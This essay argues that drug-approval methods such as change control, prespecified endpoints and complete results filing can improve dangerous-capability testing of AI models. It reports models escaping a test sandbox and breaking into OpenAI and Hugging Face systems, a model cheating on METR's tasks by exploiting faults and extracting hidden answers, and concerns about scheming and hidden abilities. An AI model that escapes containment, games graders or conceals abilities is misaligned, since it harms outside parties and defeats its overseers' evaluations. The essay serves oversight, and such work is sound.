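The whole interval has to fit within the limits, not just the average, so a generic drug that is 20% weaker on average would fail. If the average ratio is 95%, a study with an interval from 89% to 101% passes, but one with an interval from 78% to 116% fails. A small or noisy study therefore tends to hurt the company that runs it, whereas a weak capability test tends not to hurt the developer. When FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 studies behind generics approved between 1996 and 2007, the average difference in total exposure between the generic and the brand-name drug was under 4%.

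The method assumes that if the same molecule reaches the blood at the same speed and in the same amount, it should have the same effects, including effects that nobody measured. This is a simplification, but pharmacology supports it.

AI models have no single quantity, like a drug's concentration in the blood, that can show two versions are equivalent. Two versions could score the same on virology questions and differ in how well they write malware. Showing equivalence on even one ability takes many attempts. If both versions succeed at 40% of tasks, a tester needs about 165 independent attempts with each before the confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates can fit between 80% and 125%. If they succeed at 5%, the tester needs more than 2,000 with each. A bioequivalence test therefore can't prove that two AI versions are the same. Comparing scores is still a useful screen after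 a narrow change, mainly for detecting increases, though a sharp drop may mean that the new version is hiding an ability or refusing the task.

### What identifies a tested AI system

A model's name is not enough to identify what the testers tested. A checker needs at least six details.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Saved copies from the same training run can differ in ability. |
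| Fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) | It can add an ability, bring out a hidden one or stop the model refusing. |
| System prompt (standing instructions given to the model) | It can change which tasks the model attempts and how. |
| Scaffold and tools | Web access, code execution or other agents can make new tasks possible. |
| Reasoning budget | More computing, time or attempts usually raise the score. |
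| Safeguards on or off | With them off, a test measures ability. With them on, it measures what an ordinary user can get. |

An older case shows how much these details can matter. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview scored 75.7% within the cost limit of ARC Prize's contest and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize tested o3 again after its public release in April 2025, and it scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that the public version was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and other products.

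The preview and the public version differed in both checkpoint and reasoning budget, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed to the gap. The puzzles are also harmless, but a checker who saw only the name o3 and the 41% score would have badly underestimated what OpenAI's technology could already do. Testing a stronger version than the one released, as METR did with an early version of Mythos 5.2, is less worrying for safety.

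### When developers have promised to test again

Developers have tried to define how much change calls for a new test. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around periodic risk reports.

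OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgment. It covered new frontier models and small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in ability. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applied.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a general rule for when a change needs a new test. Developers who sign it agree to update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. Such reasons include further training, new tools and more computing at the time of use. For their most capable models, they also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

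Four cases test these rules:

A small fine-tune would not reach Anthropic's 2024 compute threshold, and it would take months of such changes to reach the time threshold. OpenAI's framework and the EU code cover a small fine-tune if it changes the model's abilities enough, but the developer may have to test the model to find that out. Taylor and colleagues unlocked their models with one worked example, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Drug regulation handles this better because the company must classify a change by its potential effect before anyone knows the actual one.

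Adding a new tool to a model is a direct reason to retest under the EU code, and also under OpenAI's framework if the tool is significant enough. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a new tool counted toward retesting only as part of six months of accumulated improvements. The same tool can also matter more to one model than another, as web access adds little to a model that cannot plan a search.

The EU code also covers a larger reasoning budget, at least when the developer provides it. But a user can run a model for longer, or connect it to a better scaffold that someone else has published, without the developer changing anything. An early list of retest triggers from AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, includes such outside advances. The painkiller OxyContin is a rough parallel, because users learned to crush the tablets to defeat their slow release.

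Open-weight models are the hardest case. OpenAI's framework treated the release of a model's weights as a reason to reassess it, but other people can then modify the model without telling anyone. Under European Commission guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Very few would use that much, and the single worked example in Taylor's experiment used almost none.

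### What the FDA does about products that change

The FDA already has a procedure for medical software that its makers expect to update. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results it must get. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

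AI developers could use the procedure if it were changed. A medical device has an intended use, so its maker can list the updates that would keep it within that use. An AI developer often trains a model further to make it more capable in general, and may not know in advance which abilities will improve. Its plan would therefore need to set the tests, and the scores that would stop an update, in advance, because a list of expected improvements could leave out a dangerous one.

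In August 2026 the FDA went further and asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is a discussion paper, not guidance or policy, and that it does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. The paper concerns medical devices, not general-purpose models or their dangerous capabilities.

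Its main idea is competency assessment. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA modelled this on how medicine assesses doctors, through training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Nobody can test a device on every question a user might type, just as nobody can examine a doctor on every patient they might meet. So the manufacturer would first run standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the device on real cases without showing its answers to the treating doctors. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests and compare the scores with those from before approval.

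The FDA would assess the finished device as its maker has configured it, rather than the underlying model. This makes sense when the maker controls how people use the product, but this part of the approach would not suit AI capability testing. Tests for dangerous capabilities have to go beyond the configuration on sale, because a determined attacker will try to change the prompts, tools and safeguards.

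The FDA also asks how a device maker could notice that another company has updated the model its product uses. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, describes the firm's earlier proposal to rerun a test every night and look for unexplained changes. An outside checker could do the same with any publicly sold AI model, without the developer's help. The checker would see only how the model behaves with its safeguards on, but an unexplained jump in the scores would be a good reason to ask what had changed.

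The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy with a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, supports this. It makes the sound point that a study before approval tests only one version of the device, frozen months before launch. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, notes that the FDA's device centre has raised a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

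This trade fails for the most severe AI capabilities. A device that gives bad advice will probably give it to many patients, and monitoring can detect the pattern. But if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the first clear evidence could be the attack itself. The trade makes more sense for lesser harms that occur often and that a developer can stop by changing its service.

### When checking has to begin

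The FDA can block a drug trial before it starts, because a sponsor must wait 30 days after applying for IND status before giving anyone the drug. By contrast, until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint of an AI model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

An incident in July 2026 showed the weakness of this timing. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful research model that it used only internally. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve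 the tests.

*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal OpenAI team noticed. OpenAI still let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. One of them told Axios that the agents had kept working together after finding the answers, and had turned to the system that would score them (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

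Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's account supports this. It attributes much of the activity to a model it had not released, so a check tied to public release would have come too late. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already made the general point in July, telling Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

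The benefit of earlier outside checks is less clear. Shortly before the incident, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. The main worry was scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A model might show signs of this partway through training and learn to conceal them by the end, so the final checkpoint looks harmless. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this. It intends to carry out such assessments itself and expects them not to delay releases, because they can run alongside training.

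In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own staff saw the early signs. An outsider who saw the same signs would have helped only if someone had then stopped or secured the test, so reviewing the developer's responses is at least as relevant to this incident as testing checkpoints. OpenAI has since agreed to a four-month pilot in which Apollo Research's staff will work inside the company and assess models during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

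Early oversight can be applied to AI if it starts at a different point. A compound in a laboratory freezer does not endanger patients, so it makes sense for the FDA to step in before the first human dose. But a model can do harm during its own safety test, so an outside body would need notice before a developer first runs a powerful new model with its safeguards off, connects it to tools or lets staff use it. Current law may not require this notice even in Europe, where Constantin reports that the rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames.

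The check also has to finish while the result is still useful. A phase 3 trial usually takes one to four years, which is reasonable for a drug that doctors may prescribe for decades. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 just 69 days after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, five newer versions would come out during a one-year trial. In one randomised biology trial, newer models had superseded the tested ones by the time the results appeared. Developers cannot repeat every slow test for every version, so they need a rule for deciding which changes require a new test.

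### A three-tier rule for models

A rule modelled on the FDA's might look like this. The figures are only illustrative.

| Tier | Changes | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | New base model. New kind of tool, such as web access. Release of the weights. Weaker safeguards in a dangerous field. More than twice the tested reasoning budget. | Repeat the dangerous capability tests, including positive controls, and wait for an outside check. |
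| Notice | Further training of the same base model. New scaffold with the same tools. | Run a fixed set of quick tests, send the scores to the checker and wait 14 days. |
| Log | Change of tone in the system prompt. Stronger safeguards. | Record the change and send the log to the checker every three months. |

Like the FDA's rule, this one sorts changes by type, so a developer can tell what to do without knowing a change's effect. It applies before staff use a model as well as before public release.

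The rule's first weakness is that small changes can add up. Suppose a fully tested model scores 40% on a quick test, and any update that raises the score by more than 5 percentage points needs a new full test. Six updates that each add 4 points would bring the score to 64% without triggering one. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would fix this, because the second update, at 48%, would then need a full test. The FDA's discussion paper similarly uses the scores from before approval as the baseline.

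A 5-point limit is also hard to apply. Even if the old and new versions both scored exactly 40%, a tester would need about 520 independent attempts with each to be 95% confident that the true rate had not risen by more than 5 points. That many attempts is possible with automated questions but not with Anthropic's sixteen-hour expert exercises. For abilities that only slow human studies can measure, developers will have to use quick tests as stand-ins, and they could miss a change as the makers of valsartan did.

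Two changes that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. A developer might add a laboratory-planning tool, run the full tests and find nothing dangerous because the model uses the tool badly. Months later, a routine training update could then teach the model to use it well. The quick tests would catch this only if they gave the model every tool that users have, including tools that had already passed the full tests.

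Improvements made by outsiders need a different remedy, because a developer cannot report a change it did not make. Drugs carry expiry dates, which companies can extend with data from stored batches. Test results could also expire, perhaps six months after the test, or sooner if someone publishes a much better way to elicit the ability. The developer would then have to retest the unchanged model with the new method.

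Someone also has to check how the developer classifies its changes, because a company in a hurry has a reason to describe a new kind of tool as a new scaffold. The FDA can correct a drug company's classification during the 30-day wait, and the company has to take the correction seriously because the FDA can stop sales. Whoever reviews changes during the notice period for models would need similar power, or the developer could ignore their objections.

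With these repairs, drug approval's graded rules for changes carry over to AI models that stay on a developer's own computers. They fail for open-weight models because the developer doesn't know what others do to the model and can't take it back. The developer's only chance to test the most dangerous modification a capable outsider could make is before release. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it retrained gpt-oss, but such a test can cover only the methods the testers know at the time.

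## Agree the test in advance and leave room to search

Once a checker knows which version of a model to test, it is best to decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees a score. Drug sponsors fix the endpoint, the analysis and the decision rule in writing before they see the results, a practice called prespecification.

### What a fixed plan prevents

Suppose a sponsor tests a useless drug on one endpoint at the usual 5% level. It has a 5% chance of a false success. If it tests 20 independent endpoints, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

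1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If a drug has no effect and a trial tests 20 independent endpoints at the 5% significance level, on average one will come out positive by luck, and the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A sponsor free to choose its endpoint afterwards could report only the positive one, and readers would see an ordinary significant result. Real endpoints overlap, so the chance is usually below 64%, but it is still well above 5%. Naming one main endpoint in advance brings it back to 5%. A sponsor that needs to test all 20 can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each endpoint has to reach 0.25%.

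This has probably happened often. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Researchers had not registered the main outcome beforehand on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register, for any of the 30 trials published before 2000, but they had for all 25 later ones. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the later ones.

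Registration began at the same time as the drop, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. Trials compared drugs with a placebo about as often after 2000 as before, and almost all of the later trials had some industry support, which should have made positive results more common. Researchers may also have had fewer good heart drugs left to test, which is harder to rule out. But 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without a declared main outcome, their teams could have presented those trials as successes too, and the share of positive trials would have looked much as it did before 2000.

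Unlike a drug company, an AI developer gains from a low score. If it runs 20 tests, it could give the most weight to those the model failed, or decide afterwards that a high score came from a faulty test. A developer that publishes no decision rule keeps the same freedom, which is why thezvi objected to the evidence on Mythos 5.2.

### How the FDA agrees a trial plan

Sponsors can ask the FDA to agree on the design and size of a major trial before it starts, through a process called Special Protocol Assessment. It covers phase 3 trials that will supply the main evidence that a drug works. The original rules required sponsors to have already discussed the trial with the agency at the end of phase 2, and the FDA set itself 45 days to reply. Carpenter and Ezell note that outside scientists and statisticians also routinely help design and preregister drug trials.

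The process is voluntary, and a sponsor that doesn't get agreement can revise the plan, ask for a meeting or start the trial anyway. After an agreement, both sides must agree in writing to any change. The FDA can withdraw from an agreement but has done so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Finalizes Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry*.

One of those cases concerned Vascepa, a purified fish oil made by Amarin. In 2011 the drug met the trial's agreed endpoint by lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Other trials then cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks, and in 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement. A later trial found fewer heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug. An agreed plan can therefore hold a sponsor to its endpoint, but it doesn't prove that the endpoint was a good one.

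A 45-day review would be slow for AI, given how quickly new versions appear. But developers and checkers could agree on one protocol for each kind of danger and reuse it, reviewing only the changes for each new model.

### Why a search cannot follow a script

A drug trial gives every patient in a group the same treatment and measures the average result. In a dangerous capability test, testers search for the best result anyone could get from the model, and they learn how to get it as they go.

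Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice network. The first attempt fails because the model loses track of a password it found earlier, so the tester gives it a file for notes. The second attempt gets further but fails because the model gets a command wrong, so the tester adds web access. The tester could not have planned the third attempt before seeing the second one fail. A protocol that listed every prompt and tool in advance would have ended the test after the first failure, when the tester knew least about what the model could do.

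Testers' freedom to search is less dangerous than a sponsor's freedom to choose endpoints. If the model breaks into the network on the fortieth attempt, it has the ability, however many failures came first. But testers can overestimate how often it succeeds. Suppose they try 20 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% with each. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 53% on average.

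Drug companies use phase 2 to choose a dose and phase 3 to test that dose on new patients. AI testers can likewise search freely on one set of tasks, then run their best method once on tasks they have not used. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), recommends a similar mix for outside audits, in which auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods and metrics, and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

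### How much a better search can find

The elicitation gap, the part of a model's ability that a test misses, appeared in both the o3 preview's puzzle scores and Taylor's password-locked models. Neither case involved a dangerous skill that a model had acquired naturally.

A study of biology tasks done on a computer comes closer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices eight sets of hard problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also tried four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three.

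Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On most of the problem sets, Zhang and colleagues gave the models a plain prompt with no worked examples, so the higher score did not come from sophisticated elicitation. Many novices presumably asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. A trial with novices can therefore seriously underestimate how much the model would help someone who uses it well.

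Nobody can measure the whole gap, because it depends on methods that nobody has tried yet, but testers can record how the score rises with effort. If the score rose from 30% to 45% in the last 80 hours, the search is clearly unfinished. If it rose only from 44% to 45%, the testers have probably run out of ideas, although a new one could still change the result.

### Where clinical trial methods already work

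An uplift trial is a capability test that compares people who have access to a model with people who don't, to see whether the model helps them do something harmful. Since the subjects are people, testers can use drug-trial methods almost unchanged.

The largest such trial in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and nobody taught the participants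 the methods.

The main endpoint was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

People with models did better at one task, growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without models. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended at least 35 sessions. This result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues analysed four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task measures a different skill. If models had no effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

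Because so few people finished, the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned, combining all five tasks in a statistical model. People with AI access were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The interval includes a harmful effect, no effect and a doubling of the success rate. The researchers conclude that uplift above about 2.6 times is unlikely, which is a fair reading for these models and participants. But the trial cannot rule out a doubling, and it would have failed under the limit in the FDA's old diabetes guidance, a ratio of 1.8.

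The trial was too small because the researchers expected far more people to finish. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To rule out a doubling of the success rate, a trial would need about 230 people in each group, even if both groups finished equally often. To have a 90% chance of ruling it out if the models gave no help, it would need about 620 in each group.

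The team registered the trial before participants began and registered the detailed analysis plan later, while the trial was running. After the trial, it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original amount, because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original. It also replaced the planned statistical test, which is unreliable when so few people succeed. The analysts did not yet know who had used the models when the team made either change, so they could not have chosen it to favour one group. Drug regulators would take much the same view of such changes, provided the sponsor recorded and explained them.

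This part of drug regulation transfers to AI as it stands. Its main limits come from the question the trial is designed to answer. Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models with novices who had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of whom never uploaded an image to a model. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* considers this trial alongside Zhang's and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

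A larger trial from Amazon fixed its decision rule before collecting data. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

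The researchers counted the model's help as material if it improved at least one score in both comparisons (writing a new plan and revising an old one). The improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this rule. Amazon then trained the model against the kinds of help seen in the trial, updated its filters and tested again, and the model no longer met the rule.

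Anyone can inspect this rule and argue with it, which is the main benefit of writing it down. It sets a high bar for raising an alarm. If experts put a plan's chance of success at 2% without the model and 11% with it, the chance would be more than five times as high, but the increase of nine percentage points would be too small to count. The Bonferroni correction also makes real uplift harder to detect. A comparison with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level would have only about a 41% chance after a correction for 20 tests. That caution suits drug approval better than a search for danger. The second test may also overstate the model's ability if it used the same scenarios, so a checker should ask for new ones.

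### What to do when the model cheats

Even a fixed plan can break down if something unexpected happens partway through. This happens constantly in drug trials, where patients stop taking their pills, switch to another medicine or die. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an international guideline, calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment starts that change what a measurement means or whether it exists. Sponsors have to decide in advance how to handle them, because the choice is part of the estimand, the guideline's term for the exact effect that a trial sets out to estimate.

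In a hypothetical painkiller trial, 100 patients take the new drug. Sixty take nothing else, and 42 of them are free of pain by evening. The other 40 also take ibuprofen, and 36 of them are free of pain. The success rate is 42% if the sponsor counts taking ibuprofen as a failure of the drug, 78% if it ignores the ibuprofen, and 70% if it drops the 40 patients who took it. A sponsor that chose between these figures after seeing the results could make the same drug look mediocre or excellent.

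METR had a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave the model more than 100 software tasks to measure its time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In some tasks it exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in one it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

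METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it published the results scored in three ways. The guideline sets out five strategies for handling intercurrent events, and three of them roughly match METR's scoring methods.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Nearest drug strategy | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Composite: the event becomes part of the endpoint, as when taking ibuprofen counts as failure. | A patient who needs ibuprofen shows that the drug was too weak. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. |
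| As success | Over 270 hours | Treatment policy: use the outcome whatever else happened. | The patient's pain relief is real. A model that finds the answer has not necessarily written working software. |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Hypothetical: estimate what would have happened without the event. | Deleting the runs gives this answer only if the remaining runs are typical, and METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks. |

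The other two strategies are further from what METR did. The first uses only what happened before the event, so a model would get credit for its progress up to the moment it cheated. The second includes only patients who would never have the event, which here might mean only tasks where the model would not cheat, and nobody can reliably identify those tasks in advance.

The three results differ enough to change a decision. If a company's threshold were 40 hours, the result under METR's usual rule would be well below it and the other two would be above it. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

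The comparison with drugs is also loose in other ways. The drug guideline covers comparisons between treatments, but METR measured one model on its own. Trial staff can ask patients whether they took ibuprofen, while METR had to detect the cheating, and its results depend heavily on how well it did so. Sponsors also have to name most events before they can plan for them. In EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of questions about the guideline, some argue that only the treatment policy strategy covers unforeseen events. A model can always find a new way to cheat, and counting every unforeseen cheat as a success would greatly overstate its ability to write software.

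Drug researchers cannot go back and stop a patient taking ibuprofen, but AI testers can fix the fault that the model exploited and run the task again. This is closer to the hypothetical strategy than deleting the run, and it keeps the long tasks in the data. The model may exploit another fault in the rerun, so testers need a limit on how many times they will repeat the task.

The right rule for runs in which a model steals the answer also depends on the danger being tested. Such a run is weak evidence either way about whether the model can do weeks of honest engineering work. But if the developer claims that the model cannot break into computer systems, stealing the answer from a protected part of the test environment may be direct evidence against the claim.

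### What testers can fix before an open search

The search has to stay open, so a protocol for AI should set limits on it and specify how testers will judge the result. The protocol should state the claim under test, the minimum effort, when to stop, how to score cheating, and which result triggers stronger safeguards. The example below covers hacking ability and uses illustrative numbers.

| Item | Sample protocol |
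|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards off, the model solves fewer than 20% of a defined set of break-ins to practice networks. Each would take a skilled person up to 16 hours. It gets five attempts at each task, and one success is enough. |
| System | One named checkpoint, with web access, code execution and the largest reasoning budget on sale. |
| Tasks | 90 tasks. The testers use 30 for the search. The checker keeps the other 60 secret. |
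| Check on the method | The testers first find the ability in all 14 control models, where researchers have hidden it. |
| Minimum effort | 400 staff hours, including 100 on fine-tuning, and $200,000 of computing. |
| Freedom | The testers may try any prompt, tool, scaffold or training method. They log each one with its score. |
| Stopping rule | After 400 hours, they stop once the last 80 hours have added no more than one solved task out of the 30. If that has not happened by 800 hours, the search is unfinished. |
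| Final test | They run their best method once on the 60 secret tasks. |
| Cheating | They fix the fault and rerun the task, up to three times. If the model still cheats, the task counts as solved. They also publish the results with all cheating scored as failure and with it left out. |
| Trigger | Seven or more solved tasks out of 60, or an unfinished search, requires the stronger safeguards. |
| Changes | The testers date and explain every change. The checker must agree to it before seeing any results from the secret tasks. |

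The trigger comes from a standard calculation. A model that solves 20% of such tasks would solve six or fewer out of 60 only about 3% of the time. So if the model solves six or fewer, the checker can be more than 95% confident that its true success rate with that method is below 20%. This assumes that the tasks are reasonably independent, which 60 variations on one network would not be.

A small test now hurts the developer. A fairly weak model that solves 10% of such tasks would solve at least seven out of 60 about 39% of the time, and the developer would then have to add safeguards it did not need. If the developer agreed in advance to 200 secret tasks, the model could solve up to 30 and still pass, and the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 1%. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test, as drug sponsors already have for larger trials.

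The calculation does not account for methods the testers never tried. The effort rules and control models only partly address this problem, because a team can spend 400 hours on bad ideas. An outside expert can also read the log and name an obvious method that the team left out. With these changes, prespecification can work for elicitation, but not if the protocol fixes each attempt as a drug trial fixes each dose.

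### When the threshold changes after the result

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it would matter, because a developer that sets its own threshold can also decide how to interpret it after seeing the result.

This has already caused a dispute. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as having reached the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at that level to protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model with strong hacking ability could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that this one could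 not.

OpenAI's reading may match the framework's intended meaning. But outsiders learned of that reading when the model came out, from the company that benefited from it. Anthropic's two statements on its AI research threshold, made a day apart, raise a similar doubt. Both may be defensible, but readers of the card did not know that a forecast could decide the matter.

The evidence used to judge a threshold can also change because the planned test fails. After the cheating, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR explained this openly, and its conclusion was plausible, but it made this judgment after the main test had failed, and some of the evidence came from the developer. A protocol should therefore state in advance what will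 replace the main test if it fails, or that the result will count as unfinished.

Drug regulators change their minds too, as the FDA did over Vascepa. A rule that nobody could revise would force a checker to ignore new evidence of danger. But the regulator made the Vascepa change, and it made approval harder to get. AI developers could adopt a similar rule, under which a new interpretation that makes a threshold stricter applies at once, while one that makes it looser waits until the next model and needs the checker's agreement. A developer could still rewrite its whole framework between models, but only before it knew the next model's score.

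## Obtain every result and the records behind it

A developer could follow an agreed protocol, run other tests outside it, and publish whichever results look best. So the checker also needs a complete list of the tests run and, for the important ones, the raw records.

### How the FDA gets the whole file

Because of the IND process, the FDA knows a drug trial exists before anyone knows the result. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) explains that sponsors must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application. When they apply, they report the results using the methods in the protocol and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyze themselves.

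The raw data matter because readers cannot undo the choices made in a summary. With one row for each patient in the painkiller example, a statistician could calculate all three success rates, whichever one the sponsor reported.

The FDA also releases its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed. These reports used to take some effort to get. For eight of the 12 drugs they studied, Turner and colleagues used paper copies that other researchers had obtained through freedom of information requests.

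### What the journals left out

Turner and colleagues searched medical journals for 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files, which included 12,564 patients. They compared the FDA's verdict on each trial with the published account.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
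| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 successes out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. Journals presented 11 trials as successes, contrary to the FDA's judgment, even though the drug had missed its main endpoint in each. Nine of those articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

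The omissions also made all 12 drugs look stronger. In the journals, patients on the drugs did better than those on placebo by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, a measure of how much patients vary. In the FDA's full set the figure was 0.31, so the published benefit was about a third too large.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the failed trials or journals had rejected them. Their study also covers only drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The agency had seen the failed trials and still approved the drugs because they beat placebo overall. A complete file gave it an accurate estimate of the benefit, but it still had to decide how much benefit was enough.

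### A public register with little enforcement

Since 2007, US law has also required sponsors to list many trials on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors must now register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post the results within a year of collecting the main data. Phase 1 trials are exempt.

DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* found 27,645 trials on the register in January 2021 that the rules covered. Sponsors had registered 88% of them on time. Results were due for 8,863, but sponsors had posted only 39.5% of those within the required year and 68.8% by the time of the study. Companies posted 45% on time, somewhat better than universities and other sponsors. The sponsors with the fewest trials on the register met the deadline 19% of the time, and those with the most met it 67% of the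 time.

Five years later the gap was about the same. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rules had no results on the register. European sponsors may be no better. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, on phase 2 to 4 drug trials legally required to post results. Fewer than half of the trials fully complied on time, and some sponsors uploaded summaries with the data blacked out.

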